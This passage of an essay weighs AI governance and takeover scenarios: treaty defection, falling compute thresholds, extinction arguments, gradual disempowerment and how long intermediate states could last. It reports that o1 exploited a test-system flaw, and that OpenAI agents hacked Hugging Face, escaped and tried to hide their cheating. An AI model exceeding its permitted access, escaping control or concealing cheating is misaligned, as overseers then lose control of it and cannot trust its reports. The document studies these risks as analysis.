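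Part of the gap also arises because the model ties Tool World's growth to the number of people available to do research, while Agent World can add artificial researchers. Tool World still grows faster in about 2% of simulations, where agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce. When AI agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, Agent World's advantage is 25 percentage points or more, but partial use of agents brings much smaller gains. Limits on AI that does research, which Amodei and Lifland consider the most important for safety, would therefore reduce growth the most.

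Given these figures, a treaty member might decide to leave. It would gain at most a few percent of GDP in the first year, which trade sanctions could cancel, but over ten or twenty years the gain could be large enough to change the balance of power. Each member would also worry that another was already cheating, in which case its own restraint would slow its growth without making anyone safer. A treaty therefore needs inspectors who can find breaches early, while the reward is still small and the other members can still catch up.

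The temptation to leave the treaty is weaker if autonomous AI is dangerous. Sytsma calculates that restraint would need to bring other benefits, such as safety or stability, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP to make up for the growth lost up to 2045. That is a large sum, but small compared with the value of avoiding a substantial chance of extinction. A government that thought the danger negligible would still have a reason to leave.

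### Fixed thresholds and falling costs

Training a model is a large one-off expense, while running it costs money each time someone uses it. As training becomes cheaper, more people can build powerful AI, which weakens limits on development. Limits on use weaken when models become cheaper to run, because more people can then use AI that already exists.

The AI Act and the draft treaty both count the calculations used in training, but better algorithms reduce the number needed to reach a given level of ability. Thompson and colleagues' figure for past improvements in language models implies that this number fell roughly threefold each year. The table shows what would happen to the treaty's limit if that rate continued.

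| Years after the limit takes effect | Calculations needed to match a model at the original limit | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 20 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 2 months |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 1 week |

Within five years, a group of chips small enough to escape registration could train in a week a model that once required the largest legal training run. The draft treaty therefore restricts research into better algorithms. That restriction may be the hardest to enforce, because a researcher can develop an idea on paper or test it on a few chips.

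Regulators can lower a threshold as algorithms improve, and the AI Act gives the Commission that power. But repeated reductions might eventually extend a rule that first covered a few companies to thousands of firms and universities, too many for inspectors to place an evaluator in each. Cheaper chips add to the problem because more people can afford the same number of calculations. Regulators could test what models can do instead of setting a fixed threshold, but they would then discover a dangerous ability only after somebody had created it.

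Falling running costs create problems even if nobody trains a new model. If the cost fell tenfold a year, a team of AI agents that costs $1 million to run today would cost $1,000 in three years. People who could never have trained a model could then afford to run a stolen or openly published one. A model just below a training threshold might also achieve more than its testers expected if its users could afford to let it work for longer or run many copies together.

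In licensed services, cheap AI makes the remaining human work look expensive. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, according to Dinsmore. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, two minutes of review cost $5, so requiring a physician to review every renewal would more than double the cost. Pressure to relax that requirement would grow even if the AI became no more accurate.

### What other technologies suggest

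Governments have limited some powerful technologies for decades. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. South Africa built a small arsenal and then dismantled it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile by July 2023. Countries gave up these weapons or chose not to build them even though their rivals might cheat.

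Arms control has also had serious failures. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and later used chemical weapons again. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspectors, and ran an enormous secret programme. Inspections help, and an imperfect ban can still be useful. But having nine nuclear powers is tolerable only because one more bomb does not end the world. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could end the world, a ban would have to stop every attempt to build one.

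Inspectors would be helped by the fact that advanced chips, like enriched uranium, come from a few expensive facilities. A finished model would be harder to control than uranium because it is a file that a thief can copy in minutes, leaving the original in place. A ban on strong AI would also face more opposition from businesses and customers than a ban on nerve gas, because AI earns money and nerve gas has almost no peaceful use.

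Limits on use have different precedents, some of them mundane. New Jersey banned drivers from pumping their own petrol in 1949 and still did so in 2025, long after self-service pumps had become normal elsewhere. Oregon adopted a similar ban in 1951 and abandoned it in 2023. Neither state needed the rest of the world to follow, and each driver lost only a little money or time. Such rules can last for generations when they burden people little and have loyal supporters. It is much less clear that they could survive if they held back a large part of the economy.

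Barnett and colleagues argue that governments can hold back a technology only when it has good substitutes. This suggests that governments may be able to limit AI in most civilian work, where the people who do the work now are an obvious substitute. A country could keep human judges and nurses without being conquered for it, though it would be poorer than it might have been. In war, espionage and AI research, slower human work might be no substitute at all, and governments would find limits on AI much harder to maintain.

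## Loss of control that leaves people alive

If government limits on AI fail, people may lose control of the most capable systems. The three-outcome claim then depends on premise 5, that people who lose control of AI die out. An AI that took power but left people alive would create an intermediate scenario, unless machines also did nearly all paid work.

The best-known argument that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Kraus (2025) reviews the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and considers its thesis unproven.

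### From indifference to extinction

Developers do not write a modern AI's goals line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well in training, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will pursue afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect a superintelligence to have strange goals in which people play no part. From there, the argument has three steps:

1. More matter and energy help with almost any goal, so the AI will keep acquiring them.
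2. Keeping people alive uses some of that matter and energy, or slows the AI down.
3. An AI that is indifferent to people will not accept this cost, however small it is.

Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* gives examples of why an AI might kill people. The AI could burn the biosphere for fuel. If it enclosed the Sun to collect its energy, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might also build a rival to it, and Soares thinks that killing them would be easier than guarding against this indefinitely. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) makes a similar comparison with criminals, who cost less to execute than to keep in jail.

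Some people hope that an AI with a whole solar system to use would leave the Earth alone. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* calculates how much energy an AI would lose by leaving a gap in a shell around the Sun to let light reach the Earth. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers a fraction *R*²/(4*d*²) of the sky, where *R* is the Earth's radius and *d* its distance from the Sun. This is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the AI would lose less than a billionth of its energy. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and he does not give $77 to everyone who wants it. An AI could likewise refuse to give up this tiny share of its energy if it gained nothing by doing so.

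The argument fits an AI that always does whatever best serves a single goal. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) doubts that developers will build many systems like that. An AI could make plans and forecasts and run a supermarket chain well without ever considering world conquest as a way to raise profits. Buyers of AI systems might prefer this kind because it would be more predictable.

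Yudkowsky replies that companies want AI to solve hard problems, and that training it to do so also makes it persistent. In a security test, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a computer to get a secret text, but the computer had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, used it to start a new copy of the computer and had that copy print the text. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were persistent in the same way. These incidents show that AI will take unexpected routes to a goal. They are weaker evidence that it would seek unlimited resources, because both assignments could be finished.

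Soares acknowledges that the three steps show only what an indifferent AI would do. The main disagreement is about whether a superintelligence would be completely indifferent.

### A slight regard for people

The strongest published case against premise 5 is probably *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt agrees that an all-powerful AI with no reason to keep people alive would kill them, probably as a by-product of rapid industrial growth. But he argues that sparing them would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Housing people in a shelter while industry destroyed the rest of the biosphere would require an even smaller sacrifice. A very slight wish to keep people alive might therefore be enough for the AI to spare them.

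Greenblatt gives rough probabilities that assume misaligned AI (AI that goes badly against its developers' intentions) has seized power. There is about an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, but a 20% chance that a slight motive is not enough, for example because several AIs are racing one another or because the AI is impatient. The chance that a slight motive exists and is enough is therefore roughly 70% (0.85 × 0.8). After allowing for stronger motives, Greenblatt puts the chance that industrial growth kills everyone at 15%. An active wish to kill people, or to alter them beyond recognition, adds about 4 percentage points, and killing during the takeover adds about 5. The total chance of extinction is about 25%, and on average about half of all people die.

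These figures are guesses from notes that Greenblatt calls low-effort. In a later comment, Greenblatt raised the chance that industrial growth kills most people from about 25% to 35%. But premise 5 requires that loss of control nearly always lead to extinction. Even if the true chance were twice Greenblatt's 25%, some people would survive in half of takeovers.

Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, took a similar position in a reply to Soares, putting the chance that a takeover kills billions closer to 50% than to 99%. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend much more than that to protect the environment or help aliens. Christiano expects most minds to have preferences messy enough to include some concern like this. He thinks the most likely cause of extinction is a conflict between AI systems, in which a system that delayed a few days for people's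 sake could lose.

One commenter on Greenblatt's notes objected that caring slightly about something does not mean spending a little on it. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Even a billionth of the universe might be a whole galaxy, which the AI could use for something it likes better.

An AI that cares slightly about people might give them nothing or a small fixed share of its resources, depending on the form its concern takes. Let *x* be the resources it uses for its main goal and *h* the resources it gives to people. If its satisfaction is *x* + 0.01*h*, it gives people nothing, because each unit adds more satisfaction when used for the main goal. If its satisfaction is ln *x* + 10⁻⁹ ln *h*, it gives them about a billionth of its resources, however much it has. Greenblatt predicts something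 like the second kind of concern and points out that people have it too, since few would kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain a galaxy. Nobody knows whether training gives AI the same kind.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even the second kind would help. In the supplement's *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they argue that each of an AI's preferences would interact with all its others. An AI that wanted to preserve people might want to edit them first, just as a nature lover might remove parasites from the wild. An AI could also care about the wrong thing. If it wanted "free people getting what they want", it might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. An AI might also hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count worms as people and build a paradise for them. They offer these as illustrations rather than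 predictions, and conclude that an AI would have to care about people in exactly the right way, which they think current training is very unlikely to achieve.

In several of their examples, however, people are still alive. A humanity stuck with the values of the 2020s would have lost its future, but it would not be extinct. These examples support the view that slight regard would turn out badly, but they also count against premise 5.

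Grace also disputes the idea that only a narrow range of AI values would be good enough for people. AI learned to draw faces from many examples, and it rarely leaves out the nose. It learns values from many examples too, so they might be slightly wrong without lacking anything essential. Yudkowsky and Soares think that good behaviour in training reveals little about what an AI would do once it could reshape the world. Researchers cannot safely test this, because they would have to give an AI that power.

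The supplement does allow for survival. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call extinction "overwhelmingly more likely" and compare the book's title to shouting "you'll die" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might just save the friend's life. That is sensible for a warning, but a claim that only three outcomes are possible must also rule out unlikely alternatives.

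### Trade, captivity and departure

An AI with no regard for people might still want what they produce. The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies theories of predatory government to this case. Suppose that an AI can seize everything people have and gain *S* this year, after which people produce less and it gains only *s* in each later year. Alternatively, it can tax them and gain *T* every year. If it values next year's income at *δ* times this year's, taxing is better when

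*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

With *S* = 100, *T* = 40 and *s* = 10, the AI taxes people as long as *δ* is at least two thirds. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be patient enough. The worst outcome in these models occurs only if people cannot punish the AI or flee to a rival one, and the AI cares little about the future. Even an AI with only one chance to steal might pay people in advance, since it cannot steal goods they have not made yet.

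These results depend on *T* being larger than *s*. If the AI could replace people with machines that produced 50 a year from the same land and sunlight, then *s* would be 50, and the AI would do better to steal, however patient it was. Yudkowsky expects something like this. Comparative advantage did not save horses once their work was worth less than their feed. Punishment may not work either, since Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could deter AIs vastly more powerful than themselves. Trade might therefore protect people in the first years after a takeover, while the AI still needed human workers or allies, but it gives little reason to expect them to survive after that.

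An AI might also keep people alive because it finds them interesting. In the supplement's *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it could make far more interesting things from the same matter, and could keep a historical record without keeping anyone alive. The most plausible survival story they know of is that the AI stores records of people and eventually sells those records to aliens, who might run digital copies of people in a kind of zoo.

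Greenblatt takes outside buyers more seriously. They might be aliens the AI meets, or distant agents it can reason about but never contact. Greenblatt estimates a 75% chance that such trade would give the AI enough incentive to keep people alive, provided that the AI cares about these deals and nobody offers it more for something else. Another commenter replied that many buyers might prefer frozen or digital copies of people. Trade with outside buyers is the most speculative part of the case for survival, because nobody knows whether any exist.

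The AI could instead leave for other stars, as in Borretti's branch for survivable misalignment. Soares objects that it could take both nearby and distant resources. An AI content with one solar panel in the woods would leave people alone, but Yudkowsky expects its developer to treat it as a failure and build another AI.

### Failed takeovers and partial disasters

People might also survive because an AI tried to take power and failed, and the shock led governments to ban further development. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?* that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt. A weaker AI might, but people could draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. COVID-19 did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses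 more dangerous, although scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak. Yudkowsky and Soares think a small disaster could still lead to a ban if politicians had already prepared one. Similarly, American officials who had long wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to justify doing so.

According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a warning shot would work only if, among other things, it came early enough, shocked and surprised people, pointed clearly to AI as the cause and turned the public against further development. A pandemic made with AI's help could fail as a warning because nobody could prove where it came from, or because AI helped to find the vaccine. Investigators might more easily trace a cyberattack on a power grid to AI, but people may get used to such attacks and buy AI to defend against them. *Preparing for a warning shot* is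 more hopeful, partly because uneven progress would leave more time for visible failures before a total loss of control.

Kraus doubts that society would do as little to prevent disaster as it does in the book's story about a fictional AI called Sable. By the end of its training, Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, yet its developers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. The European Commission can already evaluate leading models and order their withdrawal, which supports Kraus's criticism but doesn't show that regulation would stop a superintelligence. The escape of the OpenAI agents is perhaps the closest thing so far to a failed attempt, and it has not led to a ban.

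If transformative AI already existed when a failed takeover led to a ban, the result would be an intermediate outcome rather than a case of no transformative AI.

A disaster could also kill a great many people without killing everyone. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) groups events that kill "all or almost all" humans by who intended the killing, which could be a state, another institution, an individual, an AI or nobody. The word "almost" makes a large difference to premise 5. A pandemic that killed 90% of the world's 8.3 billion people would leave about 830 million, roughly as many as were alive in the mid-eighteenth century. The survivors might rebuild or live under the AI that had caused the pandemic.

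### Which outcomes are existential catastrophes

Philosophers usually define an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest example, but the definition also includes cases where people survive but can never recover or regain control of their future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats extinction, the collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes.

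| Outcome | Are people alive? | Who decides the future? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | no | AI or nobody | yes |
| Permanent disempowerment | yes | AI | yes, unless AI preserves most of humanity's potential |
| Recoverable catastrophe | some or most | people, once they recover | no |
| Rule by a few people who control the AI | yes | the rulers | only if it is permanent and rules out most good futures |

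A few people could rule through AI that remains under human control. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that if developers succeed in making AI serve some people's goals, those people gain unparalleled power over everyone else. Solving the alignment problem would therefore make AI less likely to disempower people, but could make its owners more likely to do so.

The number of survivors is a poor measure of how bad these outcomes are. A disaster that killed a billion people but left the rest free to rebuild would not be an existential catastrophe, whereas a permanent takeover that killed no one probably would be. Yudkowsky and Soares would regard humanity's confinement to a "terrarium" as a tragedy on a cosmic scale even if the people inside were happy, because their descendants could have spread across the stars. A commenter on Soares's essay replied that most people care far more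 about whether their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so a warning that everyone will die should be meant literally. Soares agreed that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" if people would instead be confined to the solar system, but he thinks that outcome is unlikely. Survival could also be worse than death. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might mistreat people to threaten someone who cares about them.

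### Remedies that work against one another

Some measures against one of these outcomes make another more likely. Boaz Barak, who helped devise the five worlds of AI, examines such conflicts in the July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* Barak imagines looking back on a disastrous transition to AGI and considers five possible causes: criminals or terrorists used AI to cause a catastrophe, AI escaped control, a few people seized power, authoritarian countries came to dominate democracies, or many smaller failures combined in a "hot mess". Barak, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the transition will probably go well, and guesses that if it does not, the cause will be a hot mess.

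Measures that increase control, such as restricting the best models to governments and trusted companies, could stop some attackers, but distributing AI more widely gives citizens, journalists and courts a better chance of checking those in power. The table lists some of the conflicts Barak describes.

| Measure | Risk it could lower | Risk it could raise |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the best models to a few users | attacks by criminals and terrorists | concentrated power |
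| Let AI disobey or expose its users to stop a power grab | authoritarian rule | AI overriding decisions that belong to people |
| Pause the training of new models | loss of control | permanent advantage for today's leading companies |
| Make strong models widely available | concentrated power | biological attacks |

How tightly to restrict AI may depend on the danger. In computer security, Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, since even a small hospital could afford an AI that installed updates and monitored its network all night. Keeping strong models from the hospital would leave it exposed. Barak is less sure that defenders have the advantage against biological weapons and supports limits on what models will reveal, mainly to gain time for better vaccines and detection.

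Barak's example of a hot mess shows how restrictions could backfire. Job losses turn the public against AI, and companies build fewer data centres. Computing power runs short and goes to the richest customers. Then terrorists use AI in an attack, and the American government withdraws all new models from general use. Only the laboratories and the security services then have the strongest AI, and China starts its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a similar process, in which accumulated damage weakens society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

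The case for wide access depends on how AI misbehaves. Barak argues that current models sometimes pursue a task in the wrong way but do not secretly pursue unrelated goals. If this remains true, people can use one AI to monitor another without much fear that they will conspire. The escaped OpenAI agents partly fit this description, because they were looking for answers to their assignment, but they also tried to hide their cheating. If more capable models had secret goals, wider access would give more of them a chance to escape, and the case for tight control would be much stronger. Barak's preference for wide access also suits a company that sells AI to the public.

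Power could become concentrated even if the AI were well behaved. Barak warns of government AI agents that, unlike human officials, would never leak, resign or refuse to pursue the government's opponents. Barak still does not want AI that decides for itself to leak secrets, partly because an AI inside a classified system would know too little about the outside world to recognise a power grab. Barak would instead give legislatures, courts and the press strong AI of their own and use AI monitors to inspect classified work. A monitor could see documents that officials would never show a human watchdog, because an inspector could erase its memory afterwards. Somebody would still have to decide what the monitors looked for and who received their reports.

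## Whether the intermediate states can last

AI might spare people after taking power, or an economy might continue to need half its workers. By premise 6, any such state would soon turn into one of the three outcomes.

### Why a plateau becomes less likely with time

Bostrom (2009), a philosopher, made a general argument of this kind in *The Future of Humanity*. He sorted long-run futures into four families: humanity goes extinct; civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers; technology levels off at a plateau not far above today's; or humanity reaches a "posthuman" condition, in which technology or wealth has radically changed human life, for example by letting people live for many centuries.

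As the period considered gets longer, the chance that humanity has gone extinct can only rise, because extinction is permanent. So can the chance that humanity has become posthuman at some point. The chance that a plateau has lasted the whole period can only fall, because it has to hold every year.

Bostrom also asked what could hold technology at a plateau. Physical law does not seem to forbid a posthuman condition. If researchers can divide the problem into manageable steps, technical difficulty would only delay it. That leaves a decision to stop, which would have to bind every country and every underground group for tens of thousands of years. It would also have to be enforced without transforming human life, which rules out methods such as worldwide mind control.

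This is a strong case against a permanent halt to technology, but many intermediate scenarios don't involve one. Bostrom writes that obtaining a capability does not imply that people will use it in any particular way, or at all. A society whose AI could do every job, but which reserved jobs in nursing and the courts for people, would not be on a plateau in Bostrom's sense. Leaving the plateau also need not lead to mass automation. People who lived for five hundred years might still work for one another, or might have no say in how AI ran the world.

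Bostrom thinks plateaus are slightly more likely to last than cycles of collapse. A very stable political system might use surveillance and control of the population to prevent change, in which case the most durable intermediate state could be one that few people would choose.

### The arithmetic of lasting

If a state has the same chance, *h*, of ending each year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, according to Cappelen and colleagues' formula for accumulating risk. At 2% a year, the chance of lasting 50 years is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. A 90% chance of lasting that long requires *h* = 1 − 0.9^(1/50), or about 0.2% a year.

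| Yearly chance of ending | Lasts 20 years | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 100 years | Even chance of lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0.5% | almost never | 7 years |
| 5% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% | 14 years |
| 2% | 67% | 36% | 13% | 34 years |
| 0.2% | 96% | 90% | 82% | 346 years |

Nobody has measured *h* for an economy half run by AI, and precedents are a poor substitute. New Jersey and Oregon banned self-service petrol for a combined 148 years up to 2025, with one repeal, which suggests a yearly repeal risk of about 0.7%. But those bans came to mind because they lasted. A fair sample would also include rules that legislatures dropped after six months and rules that cost somebody a lot of money.

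The assumption of a constant *h* is also doubtful, because institutions can learn or decay. If the risk differs from year to year, the chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*ₙ). The next table shows four states that all start with a yearly risk of 2%.

| How the yearly risk changes | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% | 36% | 13% | almost never | never |
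| Falls by a twentieth each year | 69% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Falls slowly: 1/50, then 1/51, then 1/52 and so on | 49% | 33% | 5% | never |
| Rises by a twentieth each year | 1% | never | never | never |

In the third row the risk approaches zero, but the state is still certain to end, because its chance of lasting *n* years is 49/(49 + *n*), which approaches zero as *n* grows. Bostrom states that a cycle of collapse and recovery ends "with probability one" unless the chance of breaking out of it falls to zero fast enough.

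The intermediate states might last, because inspectors get better with practice and regulators can correct a rule after it fails, as Utah did when it tightened its prescription pilot. Bostrom mentions the possibility that the next few centuries are unusually dangerous and that a civilisation that survives them could last a very long time. But cheaper computing makes limits on AI harder to enforce each year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* describes a default path on which slow-moving governments fragment or shrink to a few core functions, while private companies take over other public services, including protection against the misuse of AI.

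Uncertainty about *h* makes long survival more likely than the average risk suggests. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 5% or 0.1%. The chance of lasting 50 years is then 51%, because a state with the lower risk would almost certainly last that long. Using the average risk, about 2.6%, would give only 27%. If the state did last 50 years, the forecaster should be about 93% sure that its risk was the lower one.

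These calculations show what follows from a given level of risk. Supporting premise 6 also requires showing that the risk is high, and there are three arguments for that.

### If people cannot compete for jobs

Grace, whose 2022 essay listed reasons to doubt the case for extinction, argued in April 2026 that mass unemployment and extinction are the same problem in many likely cases. People get what they want by earning wages, but also by investing, forming alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics. AI that was better than people at nearly every job would presumably be better at these things too, so people would keep only as much power as the AI chose to leave them.

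Grace accepts that job loss alone would be a terrible upheaval but probably would not end in extinction. Several commenters thought this concession settled the question. They argued that even if one person controlled all the AI workers and abolished all welfare, that person's family would still have food. If the AI stopped obeying its owner and killed everyone, the cause would be loss of control, not unemployment. Another commenter replied that this objection assumes the owner has control. For anyone to survive, the commenter argued, the AI would have to care at least slightly about what some person wants, and nobody knows how to ensure that.

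The disagreement is therefore about premise 5, whether AI that escapes control would kill everyone. The step from losing jobs to losing political power also has a gap. Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that even if AI systems would gain vast power, it doesn't follow that people would lose theirs, and that few writers have argued for this further claim. Someone who hires a brilliant lawyer is worse at law than the lawyer but benefits from the lawyer's skill. AI that was better than everyone at persuasion would weaken humanity as a whole only if it worked for itself. If it worked for a few owners, most people would lose power to those owners.

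Pensioners are a partial counterexample to Grace. They do little paid work, yet in many democracies they have a great deal of political influence. But other people in those countries still pay most of the taxes and staff the police, and the next argument is about what happens when they no longer do.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI trying to seize it. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought to run. If AI replaces that work and thought, the systems could keep running while serving people less and less.

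Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP and depends mainly on wages. When companies replace workers with AI, they stop paying those wages, and consumers then have less influence over what companies make. A company that insists on human oversight may lose to a faster rival without it. Firms and students may also stop investing in skills they expect machines to acquire, which would speed up the replacement of workers.

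The argument about culture is less familiar. Harmful ideas have always spread, but an idea that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with those communities. That limit would weaken if AI systems could create and spread ideas without people. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models behave similarly.

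*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that disempowerment begins in culture, where people form the values they use to govern everything else. As evidence, it claims that recommendation algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections, but the work it cites for this dates from 2014, before most of the elections people usually have in mind.

States depend on people for taxes, soldiers, police and officials. A government that treats its population too badly risks losing this support, and individual officers can refuse an order. AI could supply the revenue and the policing, and detect protests before they grow. Kulveit and colleagues compare states in this position to "rentier" states, which live on oil or similar income and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. *Extreme power concentration* likewise predicts that tax revenue will shift away from wages, making many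 more countries resemble oil states. According to *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, broad political influence may be a historically unusual product of industrialisation, which brought workers together in cities, where they could organise and strike.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these systems would keep one another in check. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising. A remedy in one system can also move the problem to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, households no longer need wages, but they rely on the government for income while it no longer relies on them for taxes.

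In relative disempowerment, the milder form, people would stay rich, perhaps richer than today, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until people struggled to get food. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks it unlikely that humans would survive the process for long. By October 2026, CBS News had covered the idea in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

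Most of this argument applies only once machines have replaced most human labour, so it is mainly an argument that mass automation is unstable. Under partial automation, a government would still collect much of its revenue from workers, who could still strike. Only the competitive pressure to automate further applies directly to that stage. That pressure may be strong, but in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, automation takes generations to complete.

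### Ownership, resistance and conflict

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives the most detailed reply about the economy. If wages disappear, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Competition gives nobody an obvious reason to let AI own property, since an investor can tell an AI to make as much money as possible without giving it any. Even if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. And if people still had most of the money, AI would still be writing songs and news for human customers.

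On this view, extreme concentration of power is the more likely danger, because only a small fraction of people own much capital. The presidents of the leading countries and the heads of AI companies are few enough to negotiate with one another. If their AI systems gave them accurate information, they would also be warned before they lost control, so it is unclear why they would let that happen.

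Ownership may protect people less than this suggests. Kulveit and colleagues note that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth but lost power to entrepreneurs. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that kings who once owned everything became figureheads. A small group of humans might similarly own, on paper, a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's without producing anything or making any decisions. Duvenaud thinks their property rights might not hold, but adds that keeping people alive would be very cheap and that their fate is not certain.

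*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also raises a problem about timing for the gradual disempowerment argument, which is most distinctive if AI spends years misaligned enough to neglect human interests but not enough to seize power. During those years, though, companies would set millions of fast AI systems to work on alignment. Fairly well-aligned systems would probably improve one another, while worse ones might sabotage the work, and the danger would then be an ordinary takeover. This middle state could therefore be short-lived, which is a version of premise 6 that counts against gradual disempowerment itself.

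The same notes describe how it might persist. In this scenario, about twenty AI companies compete, and customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers. People who hand over more decisions get ahead, then adopt beliefs that justify doing so. Those who insist on honest AI become a shrinking minority. The scenario is at least concrete, and it doesn't require anyone to want the result.

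Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback loops in such scenarios all reinforce the danger, with almost none of the resistance that real societies put up. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and riots against threshing machines followed two decades later. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. Jedlička expects people whose income depends on AI companies to form one political bloc and people harmed by AI to form another. Fear of advanced AI could change its development before the technology arrives, a possibility Jedlička calls a social singularity. Countries would probably also diverge, since Europe, China and the United States already regulate AI very differently.

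These are real omissions, but the examples partly support Kulveit and colleagues, because a strike works by withholding labor that the employer needs. Film studios needed writers in 2023, but an employer with machines that wrote equally well could wait out a strike indefinitely. Resistance is therefore likely to be most effective while automation is partial, and people who wait until their work is no longer needed may have little left to bargain with.

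Conflict does not necessarily make an intermediate state last either. A revolt against AI could end partial automation by getting the machines banned, or it could provoke a government into surveillance that makes later revolts impossible. Jedlička acknowledges that suppressed uprisings can strengthen the existing order, and that past success at self-correction does not guarantee success against AI cleverer than people. The critique makes one path to disempowerment less certain, but it does not show that any other state is stable.

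### Selection for expansion

*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, starts from unusually favourable assumptions. In its scenario, AI improves smoothly, early systems are fairly kind, people learn a lot from experiments, and defences catch AI systems that attempt runaway self-improvement. However, nobody fully solves alignment, and no single authority governs the world. The essay's guess is that most biological humans would still die or die out within 10 to 80 years, and it calls 80 years very unrealistic.

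Natural selection among digital minds could end an intermediate state in which Earth is protected. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify. Some will want to expand as fast as possible, and their copies will want the same, so they will end up with more resources than minds that hold back. For a while, the solar system has enough unused matter for everyone. Once that runs out, the expanding minds have a reason to take Earth's matter too. AI systems think so fast that one year could give them as much time to change as hundreds or thousands of years of human history.

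The author illustrates the temptation with Factorio, a video game about building an automated factory on a planet with native creatures. The author tried not to harm them, but the only nearby oil lay under one of their colonies, and destroying the colony would have been much easier than looking elsewhere. The author concedes that a game is weak evidence, and cites the expansion of European empires and of the United States as real cases in which people with ordinary human values took what weaker groups had.

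How quickly selection works depends on how much faster the expanding minds grow. If they start with a share *s* of all resources and their annual growth rate exceeds everyone else's by *r*, they will hold half after roughly ln(1/*s*)/*r* years. With a starting share of one millionth, that would take about 14/*r* years.

| Extra growth of expanding minds | Time until they hold half of all resources |
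|---|---|
| 1% a year | 1,400 years |
| 10% a year | 140 years |
| 70% a year | 20 years |

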